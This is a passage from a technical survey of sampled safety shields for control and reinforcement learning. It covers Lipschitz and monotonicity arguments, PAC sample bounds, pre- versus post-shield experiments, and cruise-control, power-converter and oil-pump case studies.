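With n ≥ 2 supporting points per dimension, every state in a cell of width γ lies within γ/(2(n − 1)) of a supporting point. Instead of recording only the cell where a simulation ends, the algorithm can record every cell that comes within

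r = L · γ/(2(n − 1))

of the final state. This catches every real move. Take any state s in the cell and let t be the nearest supporting point. Then F(s, a) lies within r of F(t, a), so its cell is on the list. The enlarged relation is an overapproximation, and the soundness proof for the exact game applies to it. A bounded disturbance can be treated as an extra dimension, if L also limits its effect.

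Enlarging the relation can add moves that the real system cannot make. In the small water tank (without the surge), L is 1 because each action shifts all levels equally. With n = 3, the margin r is 0.25 and the enlarged relation contains exactly the real moves. With n = 2, the margin is 0.5, and turning the pump off just below 5 appears to risk an overflow. The algorithm therefore removes [4, 5) and, over the next three rounds, every other cell.

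For the ball in free flight, L is 1.1. The margin is 55% of a cell's width when n = 2, 18% when n = 4 and 3.7% when n = 16.

A single L for the whole system is often too pessimistic. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, fit a separate bound for each pair of a cell and an action. They simulate from the centre of the cell and from random points in it, then find the smallest linear function of the starting distance that covers all observed differences plus a margin. They set the margin using L and the number of samples so that, with a stated confidence, the bound holds for every state in the cell.

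They tested this on a power converter with two actions and a state space divided into 40,000 cells. The test used 1,807 samples for each cell-action pair, about 145 million in total, and took 22 minutes. The resulting controller could bring the converter to its target range and keep it there when starting from 37,783 of the cells. On a model of a power grid, the fitted bounds recovered 91% of the cells that a method with full knowledge of the equations could control, compared with 79% when the estimated L was used directly.

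*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri et al., 2025) assumes a known L and known limits on the noise. Each recorded transition restricts where every other state can go under the same action, and the method combines these restrictions. Without data, the method treats every move as possible. New data can only remove possible moves, so the winning region can only grow. With too little data, this method is therefore overcautious, whereas a sampled shield can be unsafe. The data can also come from ordinary operation, so nobody has to start the machine in every cell.

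### What a jump does to the bound

No finite L works for the tank with the surge, because two levels just below and just above 3.4 can be arbitrarily close together, but turning the pump on takes them to levels 1.3 apart. If a user assumes L = 1 with n = 9, the margin is 0.0625. The samples at 3.375 and 3.5 lead to 4.075 and 4.2, so even when enlarged by the margin, these outcomes stay far below the 5.4 that the surge reaches.

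Estimating L from data does not reliably expose the problem. Kazemi and colleagues simulate many pairs of nearby states and divide the distance between the outcomes by the distance between the starting states. They fit a distribution to the largest ratio from each batch and use its upper end as the estimate of L. If no pair straddles the edge of the surge, every ratio is 1. A straddling pair 0.001 apart gives a ratio of about 1,300, and the ratio grows without limit as such pairs get closer, so the distribution has no upper end to estimate.

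Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that, even for smooth systems, their estimate reaches the true L only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Their stated confidence does not account for error in this estimate. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) notes that estimating L from observations requires further smoothness assumptions.

If the user knows where the jumps happen, they can apply the bound separately on each side. Every state then needs a nearby supporting point that jumps if the state does and doesn't jump otherwise. The ball's hits need no extra points because their threshold of 4 m lies on a cell boundary. The bounce has a slanted threshold, so some cells need extra points.

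The bounce also requires a larger L, because a small change in height changes the moment of impact and so how long gravity slows the ball afterward. The ball's equations of motion give an L of about 3.4 for a ball that lands at 8 m/s and about 20 for one that lands at 1 m/s. With n = 16, the margins are 11% and 67% of a cell's width. The method can therefore handle jumps, but it requires the equations of motion, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

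### Corners of a monotone system

A system is monotone if raising the starting state in any variable never lowers any variable of the outcome. Every outcome from a cell then lies between the outcomes from its lower and upper corners, so simulating from those two corners gives a box that contains every outcome. The algorithm records every cell the box touches. If the system has disturbances, the simulation from the lower corner must use the lowest disturbance and the one from the upper corner the highest.

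This argument does not require continuity. If a second inlet opened at 3.4 and stayed open at all higher levels, the tank would remain monotone, and a simulation from the upper corner of [3, 4) would include the extra inflow. The surge breaks monotonicity because a level of 3.45 rises to 5.45, while 3.5 rises only to 4.2. The ball is monotone in free flight, but a bounce breaks monotonicity by turning a downward velocity into an upward one.

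Makdesi, Girard and Fribourg published a data-driven method for monotone systems with disturbances in 2021. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach further and tests it on cruise control. Goorden and colleagues had found that cruise control is not monotone in the usual sense. Saoud and colleagues make it monotone by reversing the order for the gap, so that a "higher" state means a faster rear car and a smaller gap. Higher states are also always more dangerous, so only the upper corner under the worst disturbance matters.

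Any sample from a higher state with at least as strong an acceleration gives an upper limit on the outcome, even if the sample lies outside the cell. In one test, Saoud and colleagues used 10,000 samples for a grid of 70 × 20 cells with 10 inputs, or 14,000 cell-input pairs. Although they had fewer samples than pairs, the safe area they found lay inside the one calculated from the equations, as the theory requires.

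More samples make the controller less cautious. To keep the excess caution within a chosen limit, the method needs a sample just above the upper corner of every cell for every input. According to the paper's formula, 517,939 random samples meet this requirement with 90% confidence. They did so in 918 of 1,000 trials.

Saoud and colleagues also build a second, more permissive game from the lower corners. If this game has no safe strategy, neither does the real system. On a grid of 20 × 14 cells, the two games gave clearly different answers, but with 280 × 60 cells, the cautious game's safe area almost matched the true one.

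These guarantees depend on monotonicity, which a finite set of samples can disprove but cannot prove. Using only one corner also requires that the danger lie in a single direction. The small tank can both overflow and run too low, so it needs both corners.

### Random samples and the unseen share

The algorithm in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (Devonport, Saoud and Arcak, 2021) closely resembles the Aalborg one but draws its starting points at random. It assumes neither continuity nor monotonicity and works for deterministic systems with any kind of jump. It gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with high confidence, the recorded moves cover all but a small share μ of the states in each cell.

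Suppose that a particular set of states makes up at least a share μ of a cell. N independent, uniformly drawn samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − μ)^N. UPPAAL Coshy's grid for the ball has 1.43 million cells and two actions, or 2.86 million pairs. For 99% confidence in all pairs at once with μ = 1%, N has to satisfy

2,860,000 × 0.99^N ≤ 0.01,

which gives N ≈ 1,940. That makes about 5.5 billion simulations, compared with 26 million for Coshy's shield with n = 3. At the 1.3 microseconds per simulation measured for the 2023 program, they would take two hours.

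This calculation assumes that the set was fixed before the samples were drawn. The unseen part of a cell depends on the samples themselves, so Devonport and colleagues allow for every possible combination of successor cells. With n_x cells, n_u actions and confidence 1 − δ, they require

N ≥ (1/μ) · (n_x ln 2 + ln(n_x n_u/δ)).

For the ball, this means 99 million samples per pair, which would take about 12 years to compute at the same speed. The paper suggests that knowing more about which cells an action can reach would greatly reduce the number of samples.

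The smaller number is still enough for the actions that a shield allows. Suppose the shield allows an action a in a cell C, and we delete all the recorded moves for this pair and solve the game again. The winning region W cannot shrink. It cannot grow either, because the deleted moves all led into W, so putting them back would remove no cells from the new region. W is therefore the same region we would get without the samples for this pair, and can be treated as fixed before they were drawn. If the samples for different pairs are independent and the unsafe cells are known exactly, 1,940 samples per pair are enough to claim with 99% confidence that, under every allowed action, less than 1% of each cell leads out of W.

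But 1% is a large share when a run contains many decisions. Devonport and colleagues prove a guarantee of (1 − μ)^t for t steps. With μ at 1%, the guarantee for the ball's 1,200 decisions is 0.0006%. Raising it to 99% requires a μ of about 0.0008%, which takes 2.3 million samples per pair, or 100 days of computation, even with the smaller formula.

Their own experiment has the same weakness. They built a controller that steers a simulated ship around two obstacles to a dock within two minutes, making a decision every five seconds. The model had 3,375 cells and 64 inputs. With μ = 10%, it took 18 hours and 23,655 samples for each pair of cell and input. The controller covered more than 92% of the state space, and both trajectories they show reached the dock. But the guarantee over all 24 steps is only 0.9^24, or about 8%.

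The guarantee over several steps also assumes that each state is a fresh random draw from its cell, which is not true of real states. From a level of 3.85, the tank's ordinary moves change the level by multiples of 0.1, to values such as 3.35, 3.45 and 3.55. If the surge happened only in a slice 0.0001 wide around 3.45, 1,940 random samples would all miss it 82% of the time, but a controller could reach it from 3.85 by turning the pump off once.

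Kazemi and colleagues demonstrate such an error in the power-grid model. They compared their method with another PAC method that had no safety margin. This other method accepted 1,079 cells that the equation-based method rejected. Some of these rejections could have been overcautious, but in at least one case the PAC controller chose an action that, under the worst disturbance, led out of the area it had classified as safe.

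The two kinds of guarantee can come from similar calculations. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a toolbox for optimisation from samples, computes a bound on how far trajectories spread. Without using L, it certifies with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that a new random trajectory has at most a 1.03% chance of breaking the bound. Kazemi and colleagues need L to claim that no trajectory breaks the bound. Badings and colleagues use similar statistics for their probability intervals. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that builds abstractions and strategies from data for stochastic systems with unknown dynamics.

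### Verifying the finished strategy

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues suggested another option for future work, which was to build the strategy by sampling and then verify it with formal methods. They proposed starting from a reachability method by Forets, Freire and Schilling for linear hybrid systems with transitions at set times.

A reachability tool could verify a whole shield by taking each cell in W and each action allowed there, enclosing all possible outcomes and checking that they lie in W. If every check succeeded, the shield would be safe, because no allowed action could lead out of W. A failed check would mean either that the sampling had missed a possible outcome or that the tool's enclosure had included an impossible one. The user could then block the action, solve the game again and repeat the checks.

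This would speed up the proof, but the shield would be no more permissive. If the tool uses the same cells and settings, it produces exactly the same shield as it would alone. It saves time by skipping actions that sampling has already blocked, which halves the work if half of the cells are unsafe. At γ = 0.02, JuliaReach found no safe strategy for the ball, so with the same settings it would also reject the sampled shield.

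Checking merged regions instead of single cells could save much more time. CAAP reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, and a region's outcomes lie in W exactly when the outcomes of all its cells do. With two actions per region, there would be at most 5,944 checks, which would take about two minutes at JuliaReach's average of 0.02 seconds per check. Large regions would probably give looser enclosures, especially where only some of the states bounce, but the tool could split any region whose check failed.

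Verifying a single learned strategy, rather than the shield, would require the tool to follow all the ball's starting states through 1,200 decisions and divide the set whenever the strategy chose different actions in different parts of it. A proof would cover only that strategy, but it could succeed even if the shield had a gap, provided the strategy never reached it. The method that Brorholt and colleagues cite suits the player's decisions, which come at regular intervals, but the timing of the bounces depends on the ball's position.

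### Searching for missing moves

A check that takes less computation looks for errors without trying to prove that there are none. For an action that the shield allows in a cell, an optimiser can search for a starting state in the cell and random values within their range that together take the system out of W. The search could begin at the supporting point whose outcome lies closest to an unsafe cell. When it succeeds, the algorithm adds the move and solves the game again. The process must end because the number of possible moves is finite. Unlike a reachability tool, the search adds only moves that the system can make.

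The search can concentrate on cells where a missing move is most likely to change the shield. With smooth motion, these are the cells whose outcomes fall near the edge of W or near a boundary where the set of allowed actions changes. If they make up 2% of the pairs, the number of simulations needed to test every pair at 16 points is enough to test each of these pairs at 800. In two dimensions, their share shrinks as the grid becomes finer, because halving γ roughly doubles the number of cells along an edge but quadruples the total.

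Resampling near the edge works well for the thin slivers that sampling misses in the ball's free flight. Neither this nor a guided search is likely to find a surge deep inside the safe area. A search can find such jumps by using the conditions written in the model. If one condition is that the level is between 3.4 and 3.5, one simulation from a state that satisfies it reveals the overflow. This requires access to the model's code, so it cannot find a jump whose condition is hidden inside a black-box simulator.

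## Experiments on learning under a shield and correcting afterwards

A user can switch on a shield before the controller starts learning (a pre-shield) or only after it has finished (a post-shield). Brorholt and colleagues (2023) compared these two options with the simpler one of penalising accidents without a shield.

The experiments used five models: the bouncing ball, the random walk, a power converter, an oil pump and a cruise control that follows another car as closely as it safely can. UPPAAL Stratego trained unshielded, post-shielded and pre-shielded agents for each model. The unshielded and post-shielded agents learned with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for unsafe behaviour.

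Training took up to 12,000 episodes. The researchers repeated it ten times for each setting, evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs and averaged the results. They left the penalties out of the final costs, so the costs of agents with different penalties are comparable.

### What each method cost

The unshielded agents with low penalties achieved the lowest costs by breaking the safety rules. Higher penalties reduced violations but did not guarantee zero violations. Agents that learned under the shield did better than those that received it after training.

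The researchers give exact figures for cruise control, with a penalty of 10 and 12,000 training episodes. The car can accelerate, keep its speed or brake, so two safe actions may remain when the shield blocks one. (The other models offer only two actions, which leaves a post-shield no choice.) The researchers first let the post-shield choose at random among the safe actions. They then tried three other rules, using 4,000 more episodes to optimise the choice:

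| Shield | Cost | Change | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | −39.2% | does not apply |

The paper prints the change for the agent's preferred action as −1.1%, but the cost went up. The best of these rules closed only about 14% of the gap between the random post-shield and the pre-shield.

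### Why a late correction is expensive

Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may learn an unsafe strategy that conflicts with it. In a small example of how this raises the cost, a driver can take a long road at a cost of 5 or a short road at a cost of 1. The short road ends at a junction, where an unsafe shortcut costs 1 and a safe detour costs 10.

Q-learning estimates the cost of the short road by adding the road's own cost to the lowest cost available at the junction. Without a shield, the estimate is 1 + min(1, 10) = 2, so the agent takes the short road. If a post-shield then blocks the shortcut at the junction, the agent has to take the detour, for a total cost of 11. With a pre-shield, the minimum covers only allowed actions, so the estimate for the short road is 1 + 10 = 11, and the agent learns to take the long road, which has a cost of 5.

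The poor choice came before the junction, where both roads were safe and the shield did not intervene. No rule for replacing the blocked shortcut can undo that choice. The agent's preferences are also a poor guide to the best replacement, because its estimates assume that it can take blocked actions later. In cruise control, the unshielded agent probably learns to approach the front car in ways that leave braking as the only safe option, and it then falls far behind.

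Other researchers describe the same problem. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields that correct an agent's choices intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and may then force it into a safe but inferior strategy. According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), frequent corrections can take a system far from its intended path.

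A pre-shield also saves the agent from learning about states it will never visit. For the ball, the pre-shielded strategy was much simpler than the post-shielded one, and training converged faster.

### Better shields, better returns

A pre-shielded agent can only perform as well as its shield allows. In their 2024 study of transformed coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents without a shield, under a shield built in the original coordinates, and under one built in the transformed coordinates. The agents learned in either set of coordinates. The figures below are rewards for the satellite, where higher is better, and costs for the ball and the cart-pole, where lower is better.

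| Model | Agent's coordinates | No shield | Original shield | Transformed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Original | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Satellite | Transformed | 0.917 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Ball | Original | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Ball | Transformed | 39.128 | 40.024 | 39.099 |
| Cart-pole | Original | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Cart-pole | Transformed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

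The transformed shield gave the best result in every row, tying with the other two options in the last. The effect was largest for the satellite, where agents under the overcautious original shield earned less than agents with no shield. When the agent learned in the original coordinates, its reward was 91% higher with the transformed shield than with the original one.

The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In the second row for the ball, the transformed shield beat having no shield by less than 0.1%, and the researchers give no measure of spread. They also conclude that agents did better when they learned in the original coordinates. This is true of the satellite and the ball under the transformed shield. But the satellite under its original shield, the ball without a shield, and the cart-pole in all three cases did better in the transformed coordinates.

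### Tests with deep reinforcement learning

All these results come from UPPAAL Stratego's learner and small models with two or three actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which represents a strategy as a neural network, can handle many more variables and also continuous actions.

*Safety Filtering While Training*, by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), is the closest deep-learning counterpart to the 2023 comparison. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Their shield was a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest action it can certify as safe. Some agents trained without the filter, and some of these received a penalty for violations. Others trained with the filter, started every episode in a safe state and received a penalty for each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

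| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

With the filter on, the best agent trained under it did 7% better than the agent trained without a filter or penalty, but only 2% better than the best penalised agent. The standard deviations were around 14 points or more, so the smaller difference is weak evidence. The comparison also changes the filter, the safe starts and the correction penalty at the same time. On a real drone, the corresponding gains were 20% and 1.4%.

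These results point in the same direction as those from Aalborg, but the benefit is much smaller than in cruise control, possibly because a drone with continuous controls often needs only a slight correction, while a car with three actions may have to brake instead of accelerating. The drone's filter also made each training step about five times slower because it had to solve an optimisation problem, whereas a shield stored as a grid needs only a table lookup.

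*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best return an agent can eventually reach when learning under a perfect filter equals the best return of any safe strategy. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Any safe strategy can therefore run under the filter unaltered, so the best one remains available. No strategy can get a higher return by acting unsafely, because the filter makes every strategy safe.

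The proof requires the filter to stay on after training and every episode to start in a safe state. It does not cover a sampled shield, which may be too cautious in some cells and too permissive in others. The satellite's original shield shows how much excess caution can reduce return.

Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car on two tasks. With a filter that checked each action by simulating ahead, the car never broke a safety rule, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents. Pranger and Könighofer found a larger benefit in a grid world with a patrolling adversary. Their shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught despite being penalized each time. Both studies support learning under a shield, but neither tests an agent that trained without a shield and received one afterwards.

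*Learning When to Act* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its method is designed to lengthen the time between control updates. Removing the shield and its penalty together shortened the average interval by 21% to 46% on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

### When the shield comes off

The main contrary evidence comes from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each setting. Agents trained with a penalty for violations and no safety mechanism were consistently among the best. However, this ranking measures performance with the mechanism switched off, while a post-shield stays on, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the Aalborg experiments.

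An agent can become dependent on its shield. In one docking task, agents trained with a safety mechanism but no penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with the mechanism on and 34% with it off. Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found the same effect in a navigation task. Agents trained with only a filter reached the goal in 98.8% of tests with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a safety penalty reached it in 51.4%. Agents trained with both reached it in 99.0% with the filter on and 92.7% with it off.

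A penalty for corrections can thus reduce dependence on the shield, as raising it from 1 to 10 also did for the drone. But the Aalborg pre-shield lets the agent choose only from safe actions, so there are no corrections to penalise. Using a penalty would require letting the agent propose unsafe actions, which the shield would then replace. This may even improve learning, since replacing unsafe actions worked better than offering only safe ones in the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

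### Whether learners use the gaps

Dependence matters even if the shield stays on permanently. An agent that relies on a sampled shield may learn to use its gaps.

The 2023 experiments cannot show whether this happens. For the ball, cruise control, the converter and the oil pump, the researchers used the reported shields with the smallest cells and the most supporting points, which are the least likely to have gaps.

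Brorholt and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive shields in 21 configurations, running each 100 times. In most environments, agents that learned under a shield with estimated probabilities had about as many violations as agents under a shield with the true ones. This result may not carry over to sampled shields. The adaptive shields started from a complete list of possible moves and improved their estimates as the agent explored, whereas a sampled shield may lack a move altogether and does not change during training.

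Oh and colleagues also tested an imperfect filter, which used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations during training, but fewer than occurred without a filter. They did not examine whether the agent had learned to seek out the filter's errors.

An experiment with the ball could directly test whether an agent learns to use a gap in the shield. A random player has already found an unsafe run under the shield with γ = 0.02 and n = 2. One could train an agent under that shield with a penalty for each hit but none for losing the ball. If the agent then lost the ball much more often than the random player, it would probably have learned to use the gap.

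Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to keep a large penalty for accidents when training under a sampled shield. The penalty discourages the agent from using any gap it finds in the shield. If the shield has no gaps, no accidents happen and the penalty does not affect what the agent learns.

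## Simulated case studies: cruise control, power converter and oil pump

Three of the models in these experiments represent real machines: a car's cruise control, a power converter and an industrial oil pump. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) built a shield for each and tested it in simulation. They report no test on a physical machine, and Brorholt mentions none in the summary of their thesis.

| | Cruise control | Power converter | Oil pump |
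|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance to the front car, speeds of both cars | Current, output voltage, resistance of the load | Oil volume, time in the cycle, pump setting, time since the last switch |
| Actions | Accelerate, keep speed, brake | Store energy, release energy | Pump on, pump off |
| Safety limits | No crash | 14.5 to 15.5 V, and bounds on the current | 4.9 to 25.1 litres |
| Disturbance | The front car's acceleration | Random variation in the circuit | Random deviation in oil consumption |
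| Aim within the limits | Follow closely | Stay near 15 V with few switches | Keep the volume low |

The next table shows how long each shield took to build. "No shield" means the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. In all other cases it found one, and a player choosing at random had no unsafe run in a million.

| System | γ | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
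| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 1 min 50 s, no shield | not reported | not reported |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 min 16 s | 23 min 3 s | 35 min 55 s |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 41 s | 1 min 50 s, no shield | 3 min 30 s, no shield |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 min 43 s | 8 min 59 s | 18 min 11 s |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 15 min 48 s | 38 min 26 s | 1 h 19 min |
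| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 3 min 7 s, no shield | not reported | not reported |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min 15 s | 1 h 37 min | 5 h 23 min |

### Cruise control by hand and by sampling

Kim Guldstrand Larsen, Marius Mikučionis and Jakob Haahr Taankvist designed the cruise-control model in 2015, and Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* describes it. A car called Ego follows a car called Front. Once a second, Ego chooses its acceleration without knowing what Front will do, and then Front chooses. Both cars can reverse. The distance between them must stay above 5 m. If Ego drives at random, it breaks this rule within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs.

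To let UPPAAL TIGA solve the game, the three researchers replaced the distance and speeds with integers. Every second, their function adds each car's acceleration to its speed and updates the distance d:

d ← d + (w + w′)/2,

where w is Front's speed minus Ego's at the start of the second and w′ is the same difference at the end. This formula is exact if the accelerations stay constant for the whole second. The sample states in *QEST 2019 SOS DT in Stratego* (2019), a presentation about the model, show accelerations of −2, 0 and 2. The values of w and w′ therefore differ by an even number, their sum is even, and d remains a whole number.

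With other values, rounding could invalidate TIGA's proof, as it does for the tank that gains 0.4 litres a second. If Front braked at 1 m/s² while both cars had the same speed, the gap would shrink by half a metre in one second, but integer division would leave d unchanged.

TIGA checks the distance only at whole seconds, but in this model the gap cannot shrink much further between checks. In the worst case, Front starts a second 2 m/s slower than Ego, then accelerates while Ego brakes, so the gap shrinks by half a metre in the first half of the second and recovers by the end. Because d is a whole number above 5, it is at least 6, so the real distance never falls below 5.5 m. The later version that Ashok and colleagues used applies the set-based Euler method, which covers the time between decisions without a model-specific argument.

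The safe strategy from TIGA lets Ego fall far behind Front or even drive backwards. Learning within this strategy reduced Ego's average distance from Front after 100 seconds from 138 m to 24 m. Knowledge of the problem can make the strategy much easier to store. Ashok and colleagues built a decision tree with only 25 nodes by basing its comparisons on the physics of the cars, such as how long Front would take to brake to its lowest speed.

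Brorholt and colleagues note that earlier studies had carefully designed a safe strategy for this model, whereas they did not have to design one and instead gave the algorithm the simulator and a grid. The resulting shield makes a stationary Ego reverse if Front is very close or reversing fast towards it. In some other states, it lets Ego stand still but not accelerate.

However, the grid has to be finer than the integers used in 2015. With γ = 1 the algorithm found no safe strategy, probably because it had to allow for states that the older model never reaches. If the accelerations and the interval between decisions are the same, cars that start with whole-number distances and speeds have whole-number values at every decision, so the integer game never rounds. The sampled game covers every state in a cell, so the opponent can gain from rounding every second. But the sampled shield also handles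 gaps such as 17.3 m, which a real car would need.

Halving γ multiplied the number of cells by eight, and the algorithm then found a shield with as few as two points per dimension. Increasing the number of points per cell from 8 to 64 made the computation only 2.7 times as long. Brorholt and colleagues warn that one release of UPPAAL Stratego has a bug related to this model, so anyone repeating this experiment has to use a different release.

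### Raising 10 volts to 15

The boost converter is a circuit that raises a 10 V supply to a 15 V output. Its controller switches between two settings. In one, a coil stores energy from the supply while a capacitor alone feeds the load, so the output voltage falls. In the other, the coil releases its energy into the capacitor and the load.

The controller has to act early because it can raise the voltage only with energy already stored in the coil. At 15 V, a load of 30 ohms draws 0.5 A. If the coil carries less current than that, the voltage falls under both settings. If this happens close to 14.5 V, the controller cannot avoid breaking the limit. The shield therefore has to intervene while the voltage is still acceptable, as it does for a ball that has lost too much energy.

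On the two finer grids, the algorithm found a shield with every tested value of n. With γ = 0.05, it found one only with n = 2. That shield passed a million test runs, but the algorithm found no shield when it sampled the same cells more densely.

### Why more samples removed the shield

Extra samples can only add moves to the game. If the supporting points include the corners of each cell, as in UPPAAL Coshy, then n = 3 and n = 4 find every move that n = 2 finds, and more. With the additional moves, the opponent could force the system out of the safe cells from the starting state, so the shield with n = 2 existed only because sampling had missed some of them.

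If the simulator is accurate, the exact game on this grid has no safe strategy from the starting state either. The theorem that safety on the cells implies safety in the real states therefore cannot apply to the shield with n = 2.

The grid may be too cautious, as coarse grids are for the random walk, so the shield does not necessarily allow a real failure. At each decision the opponent can shift the voltage by up to 0.05 V within its cell. The permitted band is only 20 cells wide, so a few shifts in the same direction use up much of the margin.

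The finer grids make this explanation more plausible. With n = 4, they still gave a shield, which suggests that the converter has a safe strategy from its starting state, although this is not conclusive because those shields also come from samples. But even if a safe strategy exists, the coarse shield may also allow unsafe actions. It may let the controller release energy that it will need a few decisions later.

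The million clean runs do not resolve the question either, because the player in them switches at random. In an ideal converter, the output voltage settles at the supply voltage divided by the share of time spent releasing energy. A player that chooses both settings equally often therefore pushes the voltage towards 20 V. It probably tests the shield often near the upper limits but seldom near the lower ones. A learned controller that tries to avoid switching would visit different states.

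A comparison with the finest grid could narrow the search for a real failure. Each cell with sides of 0.05 contains 25 cells with sides of 0.01, so a tester could list the actions that the coarse shield allows but the fine shield forbids in at least one of the 25. The tester could then start simulations from those small cells and let an adversarial player choose among the actions that the coarse shield allows. A failure would prove the coarse shield unsafe if the converter could reach it from its normal start. If a thorough search found no such failure, the more likely explanation would be that the fine shield forbids some safe actions.

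Users can detect this kind of conflict quickly by rebuilding the shield with a larger n. For the converter, the run with n = 3 took less than two minutes and revealed missing moves that a million test runs had not. If the shield disappears when n increases, it depended on incomplete sampling, though a shield that remains may still have gaps.

The converter's later shield, from UPPAAL Coshy, should be checked in the same way. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) built it with n = 3 on a grid of 136,800 cells, fewer than half as many as the 2023 grid on which n = 3 gave no shield. The new cells may suit the converter better, since their sides can differ between current and voltage. But Coshy's 20 random draws per point may also have missed extreme outcomes that the systematic sampling used in 2023 included. Repeating the computation with a larger m would help distinguish between the two explanations.

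### Four approaches to one oil pump

The German company HYDAC supplied the oil-pump problem to a European research project. A machine draws oil from a pressurised tank, and a pump refills the tank at 2.2 litres a second. More oil in the tank raises the pressure, which uses more energy and wears out the machine, so the controller should keep the volume low. The pump must keep its setting for at least two seconds after each switch.

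The machine's consumption repeats every 20 seconds:

| Seconds of the cycle | Consumption in litres per second |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.5 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.7 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.5 |

At other times the machine uses no oil. Each rate in the table can deviate by up to 0.1 litres a second, so a cycle uses between 13.2 and 15.2 litres. Between seconds 10 and 12 the machine uses oil faster than the pump can supply it, so the tank needs a reserve. If the pump switches off at second 10, it must stay off while the machine uses up to 5.2 litres. Switching it off then is safe only if the tank holds at least 10.1 litres.

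HYDAC had two controllers of its own. One turned the pump on when the volume reached a lower threshold and off when it reached an upper one. The other, called the Smart controller, used the timing of the cycle. HYDAC's engineers saw no unsafe behaviour when they simulated it, but could not verify it. Cassez, Jessen and colleagues found in *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* that a simplified version was unsafe in the long run when consumption varied. This is a practical example of a danger that simulation had not revealed, although the original controller may not share it.

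Cassez and colleagues used UPPAAL TIGA to compute a replacement controller. They reduced endless operation to a game that lasts one cycle, with volumes in steps of 0.1 litres and at most two activations of the pump. The game tracks the volume expected without noise, which must stay far enough from the limits to allow for the largest possible deviation. The controller must also end each cycle within a slightly narrower range of volumes than it may start from, so that it can repeat the strategy indefinitely.

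The controller measures the oil once per cycle and then follows one of ten timetables for the pump. With one-second steps and a margin of 0.4 litres, the starting range was 5.1 to 10 litres. With half-second steps and the same margin, the range narrowed to 5.1 to 8.9 litres, and the worst-case mean volume fell from 8.45 to 8.05 litres.

Rounding time and volume can produce an incorrect controller, as Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012) point out in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*. Cassez and colleagues therefore verified their controllers with PHAVer, a tool for analysing hybrid systems, using a model with continuous time and imprecise measurements. In simulations, the new controllers performed about 40% better than both of HYDAC's.

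Zhao and colleagues improved on this result by up to 7.5%. They wrote the safety limits as formulas over the real numbers and eliminated the quantifiers, a technique that had proved unworkable for the ball's bounces. It works better here because the oil volume changes at a constant rate between switches. They still had to try some values step by step to keep the computation manageable. Their controller allows for errors of 0.06 litres in measuring the volume and 0.015 seconds in timing.

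Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis*, apply a more general theory to the same pump. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether a system of this kind can run forever within its limits, even when the rates are uncertain. They also calculate the smallest upper limit on the volume that makes this possible.

The sampled shield of Brorholt and colleagues gives the controller more freedom than a fixed timetable. It allows every switch classed as safe in the sampled game, and a learner chooses among them. The designers do not have to limit the number of activations or find a range of volumes that repeats from cycle to cycle. But the shield has not been proved safe, and the model includes uncertain consumption but not errors in measuring volume or time. A sensor error could place the state in the wrong cell, where the shield may allow an unsafe action.

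The pump's shield also took the longest to compute, at 5 hours and 23 minutes for n = 4, ten times as long as for n = 2. Doubling the number of points along each of three dimensions would multiply the number of simulations by only eight, so the algorithm must have sampled at least a fourth quantity, probably the random deviation in consumption.

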